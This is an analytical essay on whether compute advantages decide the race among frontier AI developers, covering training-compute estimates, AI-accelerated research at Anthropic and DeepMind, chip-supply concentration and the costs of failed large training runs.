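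In 2025, Anthropic was probably much closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total cloud spending. Anthropic puts a larger share of its compute into training, research and internal work, at least 66% in the first half of 2026 against about half at OpenAI in 2025. If Anthropic's share was the same in 2025, its research budget was about 55% of OpenAI's. By the end of that year, Anthropic had about two-thirds as many chips as OpenAI, measured in H100-equivalents, so at the same shares it would have had about 90% as many for research. The two companies do not define these categories in quite the same way.

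The gap in total spending also narrowed during 2026, but the timing of Anthropic's Mythos model makes it less likely that growing compute explains the company's rise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic must therefore have trained Mythos on the compute it had that winter, when OpenAI still clearly had more.

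Better methods are another possible cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He concedes that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data, so this is partly a guess.

The pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that timing explains much of how Anthropic caught up with and passed OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either speedup, and again after both. On this reading, Anthropic got the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later. Nostalgebraist acknowledges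 that the data are sparse, and the theory doesn't explain why Anthropic was improving faster to begin with.

OpenAI lost its clear lead in capability during the months when its pretraining was improving fastest. Cotra and Denain estimate that its pretraining loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. 机器之心 reports that METR, which published their analysis, did not find an equally large acceleration in ECI scores.

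Any ranking of released models also leaves out the strongest ones. In November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. OpenAI had an internal model with a loss of 0.732, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's, but Anthropic does not know how that model would score on the index.

### How much compute did Claude really use?

These comparisons need reliable figures for training compute, but outsiders' estimates can be far off. In Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026, Kaplan and McCandlish both put most Claude models of 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP, and McCandlish added that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. The 10²⁶ figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, as the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*.

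Vladimir Nesov, who analyses AI hardware on the same forum, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. In his reply to backslashN, he cut that estimate to a quarter because he now assumes half as many chips and 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed of 8-bit on older chips.

Nesov also warns against reading too much into the word "most". Anthropic released many models in 2026, and several were small. The statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and the Fable models, had all taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Nesov thinks they may have. His figure for Fable 5, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is a guess. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the model that set the November record was trained in a small run or a large one.

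An error of this size would matter a good deal for studies that use outside estimates. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, overestimating one model's compute fourfold would attribute to compute almost 0.5 in log-odds that came from something else. That is about a fifth of the rise from the first frontier model to the last. The coefficient on compute would change little, because most of the 809 models are smaller and have known parameter and token counts.

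If researchers overestimated how fast compute grew, they would also have underestimated how fast methods improved, because better methods must account for the rest of the gain in capability. For example, if they overestimated compute growth over two years by a factor of four, the true yearly improvement in methods would be twice their estimate, such as sixfold instead of threefold.

The comparisons with Chinese models would also change if GPT-5 actually took a quarter of the estimated compute. Methods would then have to improve about ninefold a year, instead of 170-fold, to explain Kimi K2.5's result on their own, and ninefold is well within the range of published estimates. There is no direct evidence of such an error for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, but after Nesov's correction, a fourfold error in a closed model's compute no longer looks far-fetched.

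Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capability. He thinks that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Yet he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true if most of the compute goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning tasks, and the final run only applies what the developer learned from them.

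The cost of a final run supports him. At 30% utilisation and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million to $140 million. MiniMax or Z.ai could have paid for one such run out of a year's R&D compute budget, though heavy use of reinforcement learning would make it several times more expensive. Neither has had the world's best model. Anthropic could do more with a run of this size because it had over a million H100-equivalents to develop its methods on, so its small final runs are poor evidence that a developer with a small fleet could have done the same.

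### Two cases that may favour scale

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the most promising evidence that larger training runs produce better models. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it came two months after Claude Opus 4.6 but represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index. Todd considers an unusually large increase in training compute one of the two most plausible explanations. The other is chance, or that Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the index. His evidence for a larger run is that Mythos cost customers about five times as much as Opus 4.6, which suggests a model about five times as large.

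A model's price is weak evidence of its size, since a company can charge more for a better model, especially when chips are scarce. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credits human research for the gains it can identify and has kept the details secret, but that it says more training compute was probably a factor too.

Later Claude models fit the idea that size mattered. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the linear trend for Anthropic's earlier frontier models. Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards and belongs to a smaller, cheaper series, scored only about one point above that trend. If Anthropic had found a method that improved all its models, Opus 4.7 should have gained more, unless most of its training was finished too early to use the method.

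By September the smaller line had caught up. Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243, against 0.250 for Mythos Preview, and scored higher than Fable 5.1, the larger model that Anthropic had released in August. That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about seven after it first had the model. Ho and colleagues' figures imply a lag of five to six months for a fivefold difference in compute. The match is encouraging, but it depends on Todd's guess about size, and Opus 5.5 may have taken far more compute than earlier Opus models.

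Even the size of the jump is uncertain. Todd notes that when outsiders converted the result to Epoch AI's public scale, Mythos Preview scored about 161, which is roughly on trend. He had heard that this estimate was slightly too high. He suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, on which the model was particularly strong.

Google's Gemini 4 is the other candidate. In October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, and Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model in the family, to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt. This fits the view that compute decides the race, since few companies can match Google's fleet, but outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed because companies generally keep their training compute secret. Google had lost the lead by mid-November,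 when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the first two places.

### Three times, ten times, a hundred times

Nesov's rule of thumb is that a threefold advantage in compute over another company does not matter, a tenfold one matters as much as technical brilliance, and a hundredfold one is crucial. In Ho and colleagues' terms, using three times the compute in a training run is worth about four months of progress and ten times is worth about eight, so a hundred times would be worth about 17 months.

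A four-month lead matters somewhat, but a rival can easily make it up. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 two to three months apart, so four months is one or two releases. OpenAI spent about 2.4 times as much as Anthropic for two years and still lost the lead, as the rule predicts.

The rule may overstate the advantage of having ten times the compute. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5 despite a gap that may have been larger. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies even more widely within single companies. However, these are gaps between training runs, and Nesov was writing about companies. A company with ten times the compute can also run more experiments, and it can try again if one large run disappoints.

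Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai spend less than a tenth of what Anthropic does on compute, so they provide the best test of how much a large gap between companies matters. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* observes that various evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones over the past year. The longer estimate of their lag, which comes from private benchmarks, is close to the eight months that Nesov's rule predicts for a tenfold difference in compute. Talented teams and distillation have both kept Chinese models near the frontier, but talent has not yet put one clearly in front.

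There is hardly any evidence about a hundredfold gap in compute. Kimi K2.5 narrowly beat Grok 4, which took 86 times as much compute to train by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. That contradicts the rule if it is applied to training runs, but xAI's methods were weak. No company with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute has come close to leading, but such companies also have much less money and fewer researchers, so this proves little about the effect of chips alone.

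### Why the ranking of the leaders says so little

Much of the difficulty comes from comparing only the five leading developers, which all have enormous fleets. At the end of 2025, the largest fleet, OpenAI's, was only about 2.7 times the size of the smallest, SpaceXAI's. If capability depended on compute exactly as Ho and colleagues estimate, and each developer used the same share of its fleet for training, this difference would give OpenAI a lead of less than four months over SpaceXAI. Release dates, a new method or one badly managed run can easily hide an effect that small.

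Statisticians call this restriction of range. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores the most, although very few short people become professionals. Similarly, the order of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a given month is weak evidence of how a developer with a tenth of their compute would do. Anthropic's success shows that a developer can win with less than half of the leader's budget, but not that compute is unimportant, because Anthropic was itself one of the richest developers in the world.

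Better models also bring in revenue that developers can spend on more compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This let Anthropic rent much more compute, some of it from SpaceX, whose own models had attracted less demand. A survey at the end of 2026 would find large fleets of chips and excellent models at the same companies, partly because revenue from the models paid for the chips.

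A better test would be a case where a developer's compute changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of its models. The American rule on rented chips may create such a case for Moonshot and other Chinese developers in 2027. If their models fall much further behind while developers with Chinese-made chips keep pace, that will be stronger evidence for the value of compute than any comparison of the present leaders. Researchers will still have to separate the rule's effect from that of the new safeguards against distillation, which began to slow some of the same companies at almost the same time.

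## Could a compute lead feed on itself until it is permanent?

The leads of 2025 and 2026 were a few months each. Such leads stay the same length as long as rivals improve as fast as the leader. A lead becomes permanent only if it makes the leader improve faster and rivals cannot speed up to match. Suppose a rival is four months behind when the leader starts improving twice as fast as the rival. After one year the rival is eight months behind, and after two years it is fourteen months behind.

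Compute could produce such a difference in speed because labs use it to run experiments and AI systems that do research. A lab with more compute could also earn more revenue to buy still more, and leave fewer chips for everyone else.

### More experiments

Most R&D compute goes to experiments, so a developer with more chips can test more ideas. How much this helps depends on how much compute a useful experiment needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. The Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. With 16-bit arithmetic, a single H100 at 30% utilisation could perform the same amount of computation in about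 a day and a half.

Some innovations need many chips but very few operations. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training state over many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, but its tests used a negligible amount of FLOP. The same was true of a quarter of the catalogue. Many of these innovations do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can test them without training a whole model.

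Barnett then worked out how many of the 36 would have been possible under a cap on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that caps alone would not dramatically slow progress in methods, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

However, the requirements are rising. Excluding innovations that took negligible FLOP, the operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is more than the 750 or so that a Chinese company can now rent through an overseas data centre without a licence, but a tiny fraction of a leading developer's fleet. At 30% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, about 200 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.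 Using 45% of the fleet it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have run about 4,000 experiments of that size at once. A company with a tenth of the chips could also have made the discovery, but it could have run only about 400 experiments at once.

The study probably understates the advantage of a large fleet. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often omit later checks that an idea still helps in a much larger model. Barnett's catalogue also omits post-training and whatever closed developers keep secret. The large-scale checks may matter most. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. Google needed only eight chips to invent the Transformer, but nobody could have measured its full value on so few. A developer that can run tests a hundred times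 larger will learn sooner which ideas to use in its next model.

### More AI researchers

AI systems that can do research let a company use chips somewhat like extra staff. As an early measure of this effect, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must still have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the code is as good and concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, an evaluation organisation, disagree.

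*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a split between observers who expect AI research to become fully automated, and perhaps to accelerate rapidly, and those who consider its automation a mundane extension of existing software.

The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR reviewed the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to thezvi, who quotes it at length, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and efficiency, records of spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

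METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the rate of progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR considers the true acceleration more uncertain than that and would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considers that number very uncertain.

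Compute still matters despite these findings. Training compute may have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much as before. The AI assistants also run on chips, so a rival with equally good models but fewer chips could run fewer assistants. Outsiders cannot tell how much running fewer assistants would slow the rival down, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

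A delayed one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning is also a good alternative explanation for part of the acceleration. METR's comparison starts in October 2025, close to when nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic received that gain. METR itself says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models.

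An earlier analysis by Anthropic makes it even harder to credit AI with most of the gain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that in April 2026 the company estimated its rate of progress had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year since Opus 4.5, a factor of 1.86, and credited human research for the gains it could identify. If Anthropic had already nearly doubled its pace by then, AI assistance can explain most of the acceleration in October only if it took over as the earlier causes faded. The April estimate also depends heavily on the starting point, since the acceleration was more than fourfold when measured from Opus 4.6.

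METR had better information than anyone else outside Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. Still, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence. It is reasonable to accept that Anthropic sped up substantially, but it is much less certain how much of the speedup came from AI.

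### Google DeepMind's different answer

In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. As thezvi points out in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the report included a new assessment of how far the company had automated its own research.

The assessment was based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% to 11.9%, but about 88% still needed human editing. People were also still essential to choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training had gone wrong.

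DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose 0.118 points per month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to greater investment and more compute.

The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind's index was rising 30% faster, which matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, and a few months of data may be too little to distinguish a change of that size from noise. But DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025 and still reported less acceleration. Evidently, a lot of compute doesn't speed up research unless the models are good enough and researchers use them well.

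Google's leaders have sounded more confident. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. In an interview published at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said advances in recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, had sped up development and produced recent performance gains, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). DeepMind may have changed since the October measurements, because it released several models in the two months that followed. But an executive's interview is weaker evidence than those measurements, particularly when investors are worried about the cost of the company's AI strategy.

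AI can also help build its successor without making the whole process much faster. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that Google's AlphaEvolve system improved one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%, but this shortened training by only about 1%. The calculation was evidently only about a twentieth of the training work.

### Revenue from better models

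Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and this loop has worked quickly for Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that the company's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, after growing about tenfold in 2025. Its spending on compute was expected to rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second.

But Anthropic started with less compute than OpenAI, and the money customers paid for its good models helped it catch up. The loop can therefore undo a compute lead as well as extend one. It protects a leader only while the leader's extra compute gives it the models customers prefer.

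The loop is also slow at present rates. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's has been tripling, so Anthropic's spending rises by a third each year relative to OpenAI's. If two developers started level and grew at those rates, the faster one would take eight years to gain a tenfold lead. By Ho and colleagues' 2025 figures, a tenfold increase in training compute improves capability as much as about eight months of progress at the frontier, counting both compute growth and better methods.

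Some rivals can pay for compute without leading in AI. Alphabet has large profits from search and advertising, and it expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Such profits can fund only so much more, because capital expenditures already consume most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Smaller developers have no such income, and investors may stop funding them if their models fall behind. The revenue loop is therefore more likely to drive out small developers than to leave a single winner.

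### Taking over the supply

The leaders could also buy so many of the world's chips that other developers find it hard to grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which two leaders start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. After *t* years their share is:

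20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share doubles when (4/3)^*t* = 2, which takes ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. The same assumptions also determine the growth left for everyone else.

| Year | Share of the two leaders | Growth of everyone else's compute during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

Other developers would hardly notice at first, but in the fifth year their compute would almost stop growing, and they would take much longer to catch up. By the lag formula, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and methods that improve threefold a year is 13 months behind if its compute grows 2.8-fold a year and 20 months behind if it grows only 1.3-fold.

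This would squeeze out third parties, but the two leaders would still be competing with each other. The growth rates are only illustrative and are based on a short record. Buying a growing share of the supply also gets more expensive. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in 2026, partly because of these two companies. Google is less exposed than most rivals because it designs its own chips.

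The leaders' share would reach 100% in less than six years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's chip production. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the leaders' compute will grow more slowly, though better chips and continued spending would still add to it for years.

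A general slowdown could make an existing lead last longer even if the leader stopped pulling away. With a tenfold compute gap and methods that improve threefold a year, a rival whose compute grows fourfold a year is 11 months behind. If everyone's compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the gap would still be tenfold, but the lag would be 18 months. The lag would be even longer if methods also improved more slowly because developers had less compute for experiments.

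### What could stop the loop

Research is hard to divide among a large number of agents, because some steps depend on earlier results and others still need people. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Anthropic's staff gave an unusually high value for *s*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. If AI made some of the work 12 times as fast and this doubled the overall pace, that work was about 55% of the total. Even if unlimited agents did that 55% instantly,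 the overall speedup would rise only from 2 to 2.2. A tenfold speedup would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work.

Extra agents may also repeat each other's ideas. If research output grew with the square root of the number of agents, for example, ten times the compute would bring only about three times the output.

These limits will loosen if AI takes over more kinds of work. METR was told that Anthropic's progress still came mainly from AI assistance, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to the iXBT article, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in interviews that they expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. If they are right, the share of work that needs people could shrink quickly.

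Experiments also take time. Extra agents cannot make a 100-day training run finish sooner, and a new model cannot help with research until it exists. This delay may now be short, though. Anthropic completed training runs for three successive internal models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, so each could help with later work within weeks. METR saw no evidence that limits on methods, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this judgement, which changed several times during the review, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

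Useful ideas can also reach competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His argument suggests that much of Anthropic's advantage lies in knowledge as well as chips, and secrecy can protect that knowledge for a while.

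A leader that keeps its best model in-house protects it from distillation but gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips. A company that relied on AI-assisted research for its lead might accept that loss, as long as investors or other products kept paying for its compute.

A leader could also decide to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. METR's review covered the weeks before and after that call and found that Anthropic was still progressing at about twice its earlier pace.

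### How a permanent lead would show itself

The most direct sign of a self-reinforcing lead would be a lag that grows, in months, over several generations of models. A wider gap in points is not enough, because if both companies speed up, the gap can widen while the rival still needs the same time to catch up. A four-month lead equals about 5 points at the slower of Anthropic's two rates of progress in the April analysis and almost 10 at the faster one. If Anthropic had doubled its pace while OpenAI had not, the gap between them should have widened by about 13 points in a year. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index within days.

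A developer might already be pulling ahead with unreleased models. To find out, outside reviewers would need to test several companies' best internal models on the same private tasks and measure each company's acceleration in the same way. METR's result for Anthropic and DeepMind's result for itself come from different indexes, and neither shows whether rivals could match the company's speedup.

If the leader's pace doubled again while training compute grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence that AI-assisted research was speeding itself up. It would suggest a permanent lead only if rivals with similar models could not do the same, for example because they had too few chips to run as many agents. Reviewers could check this by comparing how much each company spends on agents with how quickly its models improve.

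Changes in supply should be easier for outsiders to see. In Epoch AI's example, other developers' compute keeps growing more than twofold a year until the leaders hold well over half of the world's total. If that growth fell towards 1.3-fold a year while one leader, rather than two or three, took most of the new chips, rivals would be much less likely to catch up.

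## What does a giant training bet cost if it fails?

A developer that tries to pull ahead by buying more chips has to spend the money before it knows whether the models will be good or whether customers will pay for them. Estimates of what it could lose range from about a hundred million dollars to hundreds of billions, mainly because some cover a single training run, others all the research behind a model, and others the data centres.

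Anthropic's final training runs cost far less than its total R&D compute. At typical rental prices, a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million to $140 million, and most Claude models of 2026 took less compute than that. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company's R&D compute for 2025 cost about $4.1 billion. Data centres cost far more again. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* priced OpenAI's 1 GW campus in Abilene at $35 billion to $45 billion, compared with $5 billion to $7 billion for a 2024 frontier training system with 100,000 H100s.

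A failed training run wastes the money spent on it, but much of the research keeps its value because the developer can use what it learned in the next model. The data centres also remain, but the developer must keep paying for them even if it has no good use for the machines. Renting does not avoid this if the contract runs for years.

### What a gigawatt costs

The best public evidence on price comes from Anthropic's expansion, because lenders financed the chips and the buildings separately. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that investors had committed $34.5 billion to buy "more than 1 GW" of Google's TPU systems for Anthropic. Project companies at five sites borrowed $15.2 billion for the buildings and power supply to support 1.43 GW of IT capacity, or $10.6 billion per GW. The chips, buildings and power supply together cost about $45 billion per GW.

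This estimate could be too high. If the TPU systems actually draw 1.2 GW, the total falls to about $39 billion per GW. It could also be too low, because the figures include only debt, and the companies that build the sites also put in their own money. The debt for the buildings alone ranges from $7.7 billion to $13.3 billion per GW across the five sites.

For comparison, Epoch AI has published two estimates of its own. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports one from the research firm Bernstein, and Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports one from Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers. The highest estimate comes from Nvidia's 2026 keynote in Taipei, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment*.

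| Estimate | What it covers | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Data-centre capacity, late 2025 | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A typical site, up-front cost | $38 billion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Large US sites, by server power | $44 billion |
| Epoch AI, August 2026 | Anthropic's TPUs and buildings, debt only | About $45 billion |
| Foxconn | Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell | Up to $47 billion |
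| Nvidia | Sites of 1 GW, 2026 | $50–60 billion |

The estimates differ partly because they define a gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's $44 billion per GW falls to nearer $30 billion if a gigawatt means total facility power. Estimates also vary with the chip generation. Foxconn's assumes 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion for the racks alone.

Nvidia expects the price to reach $80 billion to $100 billion per GW soon. The company benefits from high figures because investors read them as future sales, but the price probably will rise. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia puts its revenue per GW at about $18 billion for the Hopper generation, $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. These increases do not make computation more expensive, since Nvidia's revenue per GW rose by 39% from Hopper to Blackwell while peak computing power per GW rose by about 75%.

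### Ten gigawatts for one run

At $45 billion per GW, a 10 GW fleet costs about $450 billion. (The 10 GW fleet spread over 23 sites, discussed earlier, came to only about $240 billion. That estimate counted cooling within the 10 GW and assumed cheaper equipment.) Suppose the owner writes the whole sum off evenly over five years. A run that occupies every machine for 100 days then uses up about an eighteenth of the fleet's life:

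$450 billion × 100 / (5 × 365) ≈ $25 billion

Electricity adds little to the cost. Running ten gigawatts for 2,400 hours uses 24 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $1.4 billion at $60 each. Epoch AI assumes a higher price, $83 per megawatt-hour, and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads. On those assumptions, the bill would be $2.3 billion with the servers at full power, still less than a tenth of the write-off.

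The run therefore costs about $26 billion, or $260 million a day. Two other estimates are similar. In Epoch AI's model, the full annual cost of a gigawatt, including a return on the capital, is $8.5 billion, which makes $23 billion for 10 GW over 100 days. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the annual cost per gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion, which makes $27 billion to $41 billion for the same run.

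The write-off depends heavily on how long the machines stay useful and on what they cost. The table shows the write-off for the 100-day run, excluding electricity costs.

| Price per GW | 3-year life | 5-year life | 7-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | $32 billion | $19 billion | $14 billion |
| $45 billion | $41 billion | $25 billion | $18 billion |
| $60 billion | $55 billion | $33 billion | $23 billion |
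| $100 billion | $91 billion | $55 billion | $39 billion |

The central figure of $25 billion assumes that everything is written off over five years. Buildings outlast chips, and writing them off over 15 years would lower the figure to $21 billion. The calculation also leaves out the cost of capital. At 7% a year, interest on $450 billion would add almost $9 billion over 100 days.

Whether the developer loses $26 billion or $450 billion depends on what the machines can do afterwards. About $425 billion of their value is left when the run ends. If other work can earn back a share *r* of that, the total loss is:

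$26 billion + (1 − *r*) × $425 billion

With *r* = 1, the developer loses only the cost of the run. With *r* = 0.5 it loses almost $240 billion, and with *r* = 0 it loses everything. The bet is close to all-or-nothing only if the machines have no other use, but most AI chips can also run finished models for customers.

A developer would also be unlikely to use the whole fleet for one model. A run on a tenth of it costs $2.6 billion. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took between 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending, according to Denain and Wu. If that ratio held, a developer making a $2.6 billion run would spend $12 billion to $27 billion on R&D compute in total. With a $26 billion run on the whole fleet, the total would be at least $115 billion, which is more than the 10 GW fleet costs in a year.

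### How a run can fail

Technical failure is the easiest kind to limit. When chips break, or training becomes unstable and the model gets worse, engineers can return to the last good checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. In the 10 GW example, losing an hour of work costs about $11 million. A fault that spoils the training without stopping it is much more expensive. If engineers have to throw away ten days of work, the loss is $2.6 billion.

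A run can also finish without trouble and produce a model no better than a cheaper one, as xAI found when GPT-5 overtook Grok 4. Developers try to avoid this by first training a series of much smaller models and extrapolating from their results. A test using 1% of the compute of the $26 billion run would cost about $260 million. These tests predict the large model's loss fairly well but not what customers will value, so OpenAI could not have used them to foresee that GPT-4.5 would disappoint.

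Even a clearly better model may not earn back its cost if a rival matches it within months. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei gave a simplified example of a model that costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion of revenue and costs $1 billion to run. If the revenue arrives evenly over a year, the model covers its training cost after four months. If a rival matched it after two months and drove the price down to the cost of running it, the developer would recover only half the training cost.

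To repay the 10 GW run, a four-month lead would have to bring in $6.5 billion a month after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's total revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. This is a harsh test, since customers do not all leave as soon as a rival catches up, and the developer can use a strong model to train cheaper ones. Still, no AI company yet sells enough to repay a run of that size from a short lead alone.

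Finally, a developer may have an excellent model but be unable to pay for its machines yet because customers arrive late. If a data centre opens late, customers can instead be ready before the machines are. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of delays in power connections and shortages of chips.

### Building in stages, ordering in advance

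Large sites rarely open all at once. Epoch AI found that they take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to their first gigawatt. Lenders release the money for Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. A developer can also extend an older training system instead of starting again, which *Musings* estimates could save OpenAI several billion dollars at Abilene.

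Building in stages could, in principle, let a developer stop early. Suppose it builds 10 GW in five steps of 2 GW, six months apart, at $90 billion each. If it could wait for the first step's results before ordering the second, a disappointing model would leave it with $90 billion of machines.

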